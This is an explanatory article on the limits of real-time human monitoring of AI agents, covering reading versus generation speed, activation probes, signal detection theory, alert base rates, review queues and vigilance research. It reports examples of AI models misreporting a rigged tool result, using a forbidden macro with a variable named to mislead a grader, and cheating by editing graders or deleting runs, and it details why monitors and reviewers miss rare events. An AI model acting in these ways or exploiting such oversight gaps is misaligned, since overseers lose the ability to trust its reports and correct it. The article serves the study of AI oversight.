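# Can people monitor an AI model's reasoning and internal activity in real time?

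## What a watcher would see and how fast it arrives

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or access to a company's files, to work through a task in many steps with little help. Agents sometimes do things that neither their users nor their developers wanted, such as cheating on a test, giving a user a false account of the work, or finding a way around a restriction. Developers therefore monitor agents by checking their work for signs of such behaviour, during or after a run, with software, people or both.

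In the simplest form of real-time monitoring, a person watches a screen, follows what the model is doing and stops it when something looks wrong. Whether this can work depends first on what the screen shows and how quickly it changes, and then on how well people notice rare events.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and it produces them one at a time. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many models also write out some working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript of a run consists of this trace, the model's actions, the results from its tools and its final answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: activations, the chain of thought, actions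 and messages between agents.

### One run, from request to answer

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a run in which a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to find the answer with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model called the tool, received 492 and told the user 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

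The simplest thing to watch is the model's text as it appears, token by token. If the model writes a reasoning trace, the watcher sees it before the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to traces do better than monitors that see only actions, though not perfectly. Few outsiders would see the traces of the most advanced models, so the watcher is most likely someone inside the company or a tester with special access. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stops short of recommending that companies publish raw traces, because doing so might push them to tidy up the text.

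A second display shows scores from a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe can score every token for one property, such as cheating, and the screen can plot the scores as a moving line. *HACKTRACE* (2026) does this for code, using activations that the model has computed anyway, so the scores need no extra pass through a language model. It averages the eight highest token scores to get one figure for a stretch of up to 600 tokens. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses the single highest score for an entire run. Both methods allow for evidence so brief that averaging all the scores would hide it, so a person watching the line would need to look for a spike a few tokens wide. Such scores may give early warning. In the tests of *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), signs of cheating often appeared in activations before they appeared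 in the final output, although those tests used only one benchmark.

Researchers can also translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short paragraph, and another copy to recover the activation from that paragraph. A paragraph scored higher when the second copy recovered the activation more accurately. In the arithmetic run, the paragraphs suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to it when it answered. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not been planning to deceive. Because the method sometimes invents details, they trusted general themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens more than any single statement.

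Finally, another AI model could summarize the run for the watcher. A one-line summary of this run might be "ran the code and gave the user the answer", which is accurate but leaves out the only thing worth seeing.

### Live, delayed and retrospective review

What a reviewer can do about a problem depends on when they find it. In live review, a person follows the run as it happens and can stop it, which can prevent the harm altogether, but they have to keep up with the model. Delayed review happens minutes later, typically on a finished step or an alert. The agent has already acted, but someone may still be able to restore a file or revoke a password, and the reviewer can pause, scroll back and search. Retrospective review, or auditing, happens hours or months later. That is too late to affect the run, but it can help people explain an incident, correct the training or decide to hold back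 a release.

Most of the work on the arithmetic run happened afterward, so it didn't have to keep up with the model. An automated audit had already found cases in which Opus 4.6 ignored surprising tool results. The researchers then read the descriptions for one such case and checked their interpretation with a second method, which traces the internal features that influenced an answer.

A display that changes with every token may still have been produced after the run. *AgentDecept* produces its scores by replaying complete transcripts through a second, smaller model, so they exist only once the run is over. *HACKTRACE* can score during generation, but it can also run after the model finishes its turn and add features of the completed code and tests. In cross-validation on its training data, the combination beat each component alone. Scoring at the end of a turn can therefore be more accurate,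 but the result arrives too late to interrupt that turn.

Making the agent wait for approval before it continues gives a live reviewer more time, but it slows the agent to the reviewer's pace. How much it slows depends on the reading times calculated below.

### What the watcher is looking for

Cheating is the easiest kind of misbehaviour to describe. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses an automated monitor to look for actions that raise a score without improving the work. Examples include editing the grading program, making up results, writing the expected test outputs directly into the code, and deleting or duplicating experimental runs to shift an average.

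Misleading the user is a broader category. *AgentDecept* distinguishes falsification, concealment and equivocation, and only falsification necessarily puts a false sentence on the screen. Concealment leaves something out, as with the unmentioned 492.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a good example of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, working around a restriction. The task forbade macros, which are small scripts that automate a series of operations. The model used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. Its written output didn't discuss the trick, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

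These events are likely to be rare in ordinary use, if only because a developer would hardly release a model that cheated in most of its runs. They can be sparse inside a run as well. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated a description at every token of transcripts from four collections, 4.7 million descriptions in all. The collections were about prompt injection, where someone plants text to hijack a model, and about lying or concealment. In three of them, the share of tokens whose description had anything to do with the threat ranged from 1.3% to 30%, depending on the collection and the model. Researchers had assembled this material to study threats, so a day of normal traffic would presumably be thinner still. (The fourth collection ranged from 68% to 86%, but there the prompt itself told the model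 to guard an access code, and descriptions of a model dutifully doing so counted too.)

A single act of cheating can also spread over several steps, and *Aligning Autoresearch* tells its monitor to expect this. Suppose an agent deletes a failed experiment, then forty commands later reports the average of the experiments that remain. The deletion on its own is housekeeping, but the report turns it into cheating. Neither step would look alarming on the screen, so a live watcher would have to remember the deletion and connect it with the report.

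Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as the behaviour being watched for. In the arithmetic run, the user received the correct answer. One reviewer might call that good sense about a broken tool, while another might call it a false report, given the instructions. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this as a general difficulty for research, because it is very hard to tell from an output or a transcript whether the behaviour took place. Researchers therefore use rules of thumb, which introduce errors into the labels. People who disagree about the labels will also disagree about whether a watcher missed anything.

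### Reading speed and writing speed

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) calculated this average from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. If a token is three quarters of a word, 238 words a minute is about 317 tokens a minute, or 5.3 a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, a round number used here for illustration, writes about 19 times as fast as the average adult reads.

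Actual speeds fall on both sides of 100 tokens a second. *Comparison of Models*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides a model's output tokens by the total time of the request. That time includes the wait for the first token, so text streams slightly faster than the reported speeds. By this measure, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, released in September 2026, at 62 tokens a second. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led the firm's intelligence ranking in November. Anthropic rates Fable 5.2 as up to 30% faster, with a fast mode that multiplies its speed by up to 2.5, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The table applies both factors to Fable 5.1's measured speed. The speeds of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*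 and *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, respectively.

| Reader or model | Tokens a second | Multiple of the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reading 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 45 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 81 | up to 15 |
| GLM-5.2, reasoning switched off | 141 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to about 200 | up to 38 |

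A watcher could not keep up by reading faster. Brysbaert finds no evidence that people can choose among several reading speeds, apart from switching between reading and scanning for particular words. Ronald Carver, one of the researchers he reviews, put scanning at 650 words a minute, or 14 tokens a second. That is less than a third of the speed of the slowest model in the table, and scanning helps only a watcher who knows which words to look for. Nobody would have known to look for "No_macro_used". Brysbaert also cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who hold that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute, or 22 tokens a second, without a severe loss of understanding.

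The average of 238 words a minute is probably too high for monitoring. Some older reading tests asked students to find an awkward word that spoiled each paragraph, which is closer to monitoring than reading for content is. Students read easy passages at about 309 words a minute. On two tests with harder passages, they read at 212 and, in the slowest group, 130. Fable 5.1 writes 21 times faster than that slowest group read, which was under 3 tokens a second. Reasoning traces also contain code, file paths and half-sentences, which neither the reading studies nor the conversion of three quarters of a word per token was designed for.

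A person reading along falls further behind as a task goes on. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes 19.2 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' test set. At 45 tokens a second, it would produce about 52,000 tokens, or close to 80 A4 pages, which an average reader would need two hours and 43 minutes to read. If the agent had to wait until someone had read everything, the 19-minute task would take nearly three hours. Agents pause while their tools run, which lets a reader catch up a little, but the pauses would have to take up seven eighths of the total time for the reader to keep up.

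Descriptions of activations make the problem far worse. Torrielli and colleagues report that the publicly released models that write them produce about 130 tokens for each activation. One description takes 25 seconds to read, during which the monitored model, at 62 tokens a second, writes some 1,500 more tokens. Descriptions for all 52,000 tokens of the example run would take 355 hours to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical even to generate them for every token of a long transcript. Torrielli and colleagues could explain only 5% of tokens, chosen from the layout of the conversation, and keep about 96% of the success rate on three of their four collections, where success means that at least one of the descriptions is relevant. For the example run, 5% still leaves nearly 18 hours of reading.

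Probe scores are quicker to read than text, because a person can take in a line on a chart at a glance. But at 62 tokens a second, each score is the newest on the screen for only 16 milliseconds, so a spike has to stay visible or sound an alarm for anyone to notice it. A person can also keep up by reading a summary, but for Fable 5.1 it must be at most a twelfth as long as the original text, and the reader must do nothing else. A summary also necessarily arrives after the events it covers.

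### Counting what the watcher catches

Researchers who study detection sort every judgement into one of four outcomes. Suppose a reviewer spends 200 minutes reading 1,000 one-line summaries of agents' steps. Ten of the summaries describe real cheating. The reviewer flags seven of those ten and 30 of the 990 harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The reviewer flags a real signal | 7 |
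| Miss | The reviewer lets a real signal pass | 3 |
| False alarm | The reviewer flags a harmless item | 30 |
| Correct rejection | The reviewer lets a harmless item pass | 960 |
| Hit rate | Hits as a share of real signals | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms as a share of harmless items | 30 of 990, or 3% |
| Event rate | Items that pass the reviewer each minute, whether or not they matter | 5 |
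| Prevalence | Real signals as a share of all items | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |

Event rate and prevalence both depend on what counts as an item. GPT-6 Astra's output has an event rate of 2,700 a minute if each token is an item, but only 1 a minute if each item is a summary of one minute's output. If the agent spends 500 of its 52,000 tokens on cheating, the prevalence is about 1% by token, about 5% by summary if the cheating falls within a single minute, and 100% if the whole run is one item. A hit rate measured with one kind of item may therefore not hold for another.

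## What theory says about catching rare events

The reviewer in the last example caught seven of the ten real cases and flagged 30 harmless summaries. To catch nine, the reviewer could get better at telling cheating from honest work, or could simply flag more summaries. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists later adopted, measures these two changes separately.

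### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that a watcher reduces everything about an item to one number, the strength of the evidence that it is a real signal. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use eye pressure as an example in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 therefore means the eye has glaucoma, but even a careful doctor can't tell from a reading of 25, because both kinds of eye produce it.

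On a plot of how often each strength of evidence occurs, harmless items form one hump and real signals form another further to the right. In the standard version, which Landy describes in *Signal Detection Theory*, both humps are bell curves with the same spread. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the watcher's sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the watcher is guessing, and when d′ is 4, they barely overlap.

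The watcher also needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags everything above it. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it, so moving the criterion raises or lowers both rates together. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer, catching 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flagging 20 of 100 healthy women. Acting on a 2% chance instead, the radiologist catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. Because d′ is about 1.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, the radiologist is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and only requires less evidence to act.

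The same arithmetic works for the reviewer of summaries. A false-alarm rate of 3% means the criterion is 1.9 standard deviations above the average harmless summary, and a hit rate of 70% means it is 0.5 standard deviations below the average real case. Adding these distances gives a d′ of 2.4.

### Where a rational watcher draws the line

Suppose the watcher has looked at an item and thinks it is a real signal with probability P. If it is real, flagging it gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, flagging it gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore worthwhile when

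P / (1 − P) ≥ (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Bayes' rule splits the left side into two factors. One is the odds before the watcher looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier this evidence is to come from a real signal than from a harmless item. Moving the prior odds to the right side gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a flag, known as β:

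β = ((1 − p) / p) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Landy shows that, for bell curves, the formula puts the criterion d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the average for harmless cases.

If being right matters equally for real and harmless items, the second fraction is 1 and the criterion depends only on prevalence. The table shows what the reviewer with a d′ of 2.4 should do in that case.

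| Prevalence | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 61% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 24% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 5% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.02% | practically 0 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling signals from harmless items in every row. When signals are rare, most items that look moderately suspicious are harmless, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible flags an item only on overwhelming evidence, which rarely appears. If 1 item in 100,000 is a signal, a reviewer who never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

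Misses usually do more harm than false alarms, which brings the criterion back down. If being right about a real case is worth 100 times as much as being right about a harmless one, β at a prevalence of 1 in 100 falls from 99 to about 1, and the hit rate returns to 88%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the same weighting gives a β of 1,000 and a hit rate of 5%. Raising that hit rate to 88% would require a ratio of 100,000 to 1, and the reviewer would then flag 12% of all harmless traffic.

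Landy describes airport baggage screeners and radiologists as stuck between these two pressures, and adds that people seem poor at finding the best criterion when signals make up much more or much less than half of all items. (The next section covers laboratory studies of this prevalence effect.) A reviewer of AI transcripts may have a further problem, because a false alarm wastes somebody's time the same day, while a miss may never be discovered. The reviewer's habits could then give the two errors quite different weights from those the developer would specify.

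### What an alert is worth

Since nobody can read everything a model writes, the obvious remedy is to let an automated monitor read it all and send people only the alerts. How useful the alerts are depends on the positive predictive value, the share of them that are real. Bayes' rule gives it from the prevalence p, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

positive predictive value = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

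If a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day and 10 contain real misbehaviour, a monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9.5 of the 10 on an average day. These are round numbers for illustration, and the monitor is a good one, with a d′ of almost 4. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 transcripts, which adds about 10,000 false alarms, so under 0.1% of its alerts are real. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours a day, or 209 people working eight hours each. A reviewer who reads 48 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 22 working days.

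Those reviewers face the same rare-event problem that the monitor was supposed to solve. About 1 in 1,000 of the cases they review is real, and at that rate a reviewer with a d′ of 2.4 who weighted misses and false alarms equally would miss 95% of the real cases.

A better hit rate would barely help. Even a perfect one would leave the share of real alerts at 0.1%, because the false alarms come from a group of transcripts 100,000 times as large. The company can make the monitor stricter instead, at the price of some hits. If the evidence follows the bell curves described above, the trade-off looks like this:

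| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught, of 10 | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,009 | 0.09% | 1,668 |
| 0.1% | 8.1 | 1,008 | 0.8% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 106 | 6% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 3.8 | 14 | 28% | 2.3 |

The lower rows look attractive, since three people could handle 106 alerts a day. But they depend on the far tail of the harmless curve, where the bell shape is least trustworthy. A few thousand odd but innocent transcripts would ruin them. (Adding another monitor between the first one and the reviewers also changes the sums, and a later section on triage works that through.)

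*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why it is hard to detect rare break-ins on a computer network without raising mostly false alarms. It considers a small network that logs a million records a day, which Axelsson grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them break-ins. A detector that catches both break-ins but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other events would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system much more than missed intrusions do. He also didn't expect faster computers to help, because they would produce more records without more break-ins. The same presumably applies to a company that runs more AI agents each month.

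Published test results can hide the problem, because test sets contain far more misbehaviour than real traffic is likely to. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for rogue agents, an AI monitor had a hit rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, 60% of its alerts were real. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic rate. If only 10 runs in a million were rogue, about one alert in 5,900 would be real. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) report the share of harmful runs a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how common misuse is. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but at a million transcripts a day, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. In practice, the number of false alarms a company can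 handle depends on how many reviewers it has.

### How long an alert waits

Live review needs more reviewers than the average workload requires, because alerts arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. The key quantity is utilisation (ρ), the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work fills. A reviewer who receives three ten-minute alerts an hour is at 50%. At 100% or above, the backlog grows without limit.

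Delays become serious well before that. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model teams whose members check AI-written drafts. They use a standard result for a single queue in which items arrive at random:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per item

Here c² measures how much handling times vary. It is 0 if every alert takes equally long and 1 for a common textbook mix of many short alerts and a few long ones. With that mix and an average of ten minutes per alert, one reviewer's queue behaves as follows:

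| Utilisation | Alerts an hour | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 5.7 | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 5.94 | 16.5 hours |

When a reviewer's workload rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99% of capacity, alerts wait eleven times as long. Random arrivals come in clumps. A reviewer with time to spare clears each clump in the next quiet spell, but a reviewer who is almost fully occupied has few quiet spells, so one clump is still waiting when the next arrives. Alerts about agents may be clumpier than the formula assumes, since one strange run could set off several.

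Large teams do better, because whoever is free takes the next alert. The 10,009 daily alerts in the example would keep 69.5 people busy around the clock. With 70 reviewers always on duty, an alert would wait just under 20 minutes on average, according to a formula for teams that Besanson (2026) uses in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on AI agents. But if the number of alerts rose by 1%, they would arrive faster than the team could review them.

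Whether a 20-minute wait matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count oversight as real-time only if it comes before the harm. Besanson quantifies this by treating review as too late once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action. In Besanson's example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and refuses it if nobody has decided by then, so a reviewer who needs ten minutes to read the case would have to start at once.

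Even a reviewer who is busy only half the time takes an average of 20 minutes to reach a verdict, including the wait and the reading. GPT-6 Astra finishes an average task in Artificial Analysis' test set in 19 minutes. Unless the agent has to pause for review, many of this reviewer's verdicts will come after it has finished. Making the agent pause protects against the real cases, but in the example it would also delay 10,000 honest runs a day.

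One way to protect reviewers is to limit their work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, caps the total time that reviewers spend, for instance at 100 hours a week. The cap limits their workload, and it also limits the backlog if the institution admits no more cases than they can handle. By Little's law, the expected delay is the backlog divided by the number of items cleared per hour. But the example monitor creates about 11,700 hours of review a week, so under a 100-hour cap reviewers could check fewer than 1% of its alerts.

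Without a cap, reviewers may themselves limit how many drafts they check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking one draft delays everything behind it, so an efficient reviewer checks only the drafts whose perceived risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when delays are more harmful and falls when errors are more harmful or checking is more effective. In one worked case, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer therefore lets riskier drafts through unchecked just when there are more errors to find. This is a theoretical result, and it does not assume that reviewers are tired or careless.

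### When more review catches less

Tiredness adds another effect, which Turan (2026) models in *Oversight Has a Capacity* using an approval gate for a coding agent. A guard combining fixed rules and a language model scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

Turan assumes that this person catches every dangerous action at first, up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

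reliability after ℓ reviews = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), for ℓ above C

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th action. A low threshold sends the reviewer too many actions, and a high one lets the guard approve dangerous actions without human review. Turan simulated the full range of thresholds on 125 actions, including many deliberately hard cases.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
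|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending the reviewer everything is worse than sending about two thirds, because the reviewer gets tired. Turan counted the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so without fatigue the best policy would have been to send almost everything.

The order of review matters as much as fatigue does. Under Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so an extra review does harm only when it uses up attention before a more dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, adding safe-looking ones at the end could only increase the number caught. Someone reviewing yesterday's alerts can sort them by risk, but a live reviewer has to take actions as they come.

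The data are a weak guide to rare events because most of the actions in them were labelled dangerous. Working alone, Turan judged 83 of the 125 actions (66%) dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. To see how debatable such labels are, Turan had a language model label the set three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Attitudes to risk can therefore change many of the labels, but this test didn't measure how far human reviewers would agree.

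No people took part in the fatigue simulation either. Turan states that the central result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which a system learns to divide image-labelling tasks between an AI model and a simulated expert. That expert warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. The reviewer cannot recover during a session in either simulation. Turan chose the fatigue curve's slope and floor and the three capacities, and proposes measuring the curve in a study of real reviewers.

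## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare signals

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1940s by having people watch simple displays and counting the signals they miss. People usually catch a smaller share of signals the longer they watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share when signals are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. This is called the prevalence effect, and rest alone does not eliminate it.

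### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They missed more and more submarines as a watch went on, despite extensive training and good reason to concentrate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

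In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a 6-inch pointer moved one step a second around a plain white surface. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports a schedule of 12 skips in 20 minutes. The computer version in Ouyang's *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011) has 12 skips in each half-hour, all within the first 20 minutes. On the half-hour schedule, a two-hour watch contains 48 skips among 7,200 steps, a prevalence of 0.7%.

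Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Experiments with many other tasks have since found a similar pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also tested ways of keeping people alert. Some watchers had to listen for telephone instructions during their two-hour watch. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but when a message after an hour told them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Others had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, when they knew to expect more signals. This made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and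 Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as a helpful interruption and conclude that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling reviewers to take extra care with a new AI model would probably not keep them alert for a whole shift.

### What makes the decline steeper

People detect signals more slowly and less often when harmless items arrive faster, even if signals make up the same share of all items. Faint or brief signals are also harder to detect, although leaving a signal on the screen for longer than about four seconds helps little more. People also do worse when they don't know where a signal will appear, or when items arrive at irregular intervals and leave no predictable moment to rest.

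Relying on memory makes the task harder, as Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks, and about one sound in 15 was a target. Some heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in one, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard tones and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to remember the normal loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that everyone became more reluctant to report a target. Sensitivity (d′) fell only among listeners who heard the faster sounds and had to remember the normal loudness. Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies had traced losses of sensitivity to the same combination of speed and memory, with "fast" meaning at least 24 items a minute.

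In a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, Judi See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in many more situations. They compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch. The table gives the average loss relative to the variability in the data, with the number of conditions in brackets, and uses figures reproduced by Klein and Feltmate. Physical signals differ in something like brightness or loudness, while symbolic ones depend on what a letter or number means.

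| What the watcher needs | Event rate | Physical signals | Symbolic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current item | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Only the current item | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| A remembered standard | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| A remembered standard | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Monitoring model reasoning belongs in the right-hand column and usually in the lower half, where the averages come from only eight conditions. The measurements are also questionable, because many of these experiments produced too few false alarms to tell whether people became less sensitive to signals or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them.

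### Where a reasoning stream fits

The next table sets a live reasoning trace against each factor.

| Factor | Detection suffers when | A live reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Items arrive quickly | Very fast as the model writes it, slow as a person reads it |
| Strength of the signal | Signals are faint or brief | The letters are clear, but the meaning can be subtle |
| Memory | The watcher must remember a standard | Usually, because the user's instructions and earlier steps matter |
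| Timing | Items arrive irregularly | Yes, with bursts of text between pauses for tools |
| Location | A signal could appear in several places | Only if the watcher has several windows open |

Event rate is the hardest to classify. If sentences average 20 words, Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 140 sentences a minute, well above Parasuraman's threshold of 24 items a minute, but an average reader gets through only 12. In the clock test, a watcher who kept looking could see every step of the pointer, whereas a person following a model at full speed never reads most of its sentences. That loss is in addition to any the vigilance experiments measured. One-line summaries once a minute would lower the event rate to a level at which Parasuraman's listeners kept their sensitivity.

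The demand on memory is easier to judge, because a reviewer may have to connect steps that are forty commands apart, as with the deleted experiment. Parasuraman's listeners had to remember one loudness for 45 minutes, whereas a reviewer's standard changes with every task, since one user may forbid an action that another requested.

The strongest reason to doubt that these findings apply to reading a model's reasoning is that reading is more interesting than watching a dial. A reviewer follows the reasoning as it develops and may care how it ends. Experiments on complex displays have had conflicting results on whether this helps. Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal onward. Jack Adams and colleagues used displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal, and found little or no decline over several hours,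 though their watchers still missed many signals. In later work by Joel Warm and colleagues, people who compared pairs of digits got worse over time under a simple rule and better under a more complicated one. Another group failed to reproduce the improvement and found that too much mental work brought the decline back. Detection could therefore hold up or decline when a reviewer reads a trace, depending on how hard the text is and how much of it the reviewer can follow.

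### Why detection falls

In one theory, watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. In another, the supply stays the same but drifts towards other thoughts, as in mind-wandering. Either process should reduce sensitivity, the watcher's ability to tell signals from harmless items.

A watcher could also stay just as perceptive but become stricter about what to report. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Angus Craig reviewed 30 studies and found strong support for this account, in which the number of reports gradually falls towards the number of signals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) also describes an argument that motivation and effort, more than fatigue, lead watchers to become stricter.

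Finally, a watcher's attention can lapse completely. During a lapse, their response doesn't depend on the display, so they can miss even an obvious signal. A clearer signal would help a tired or strict watcher, but it would help someone in a lapse only if it was loud or bright enough to bring their attention back.

These explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect several to apply at once. Knowing which matters most is still useful, because rest might restore depleted resources, while a strict criterion calls for different instructions or feedback. A falling hit rate is consistent with all of them. A watcher who adopts a stricter criterion also makes fewer false alarms, which helps to distinguish this change from lower sensitivity. But many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start, so the number can't fall much further, and a stricter criterion then looks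 like lower sensitivity.

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek raised this objection in 2016 and tested it by asking people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw the names of other kinds of animal, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared targets only with these near misses, they found that people became more reluctant over time to report a target but no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in either. An online repetition, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), reproduced the result with corrected measures of detection but not with the traditional ones. Settling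 the dispute therefore required better measures more than another experiment of the same kind.

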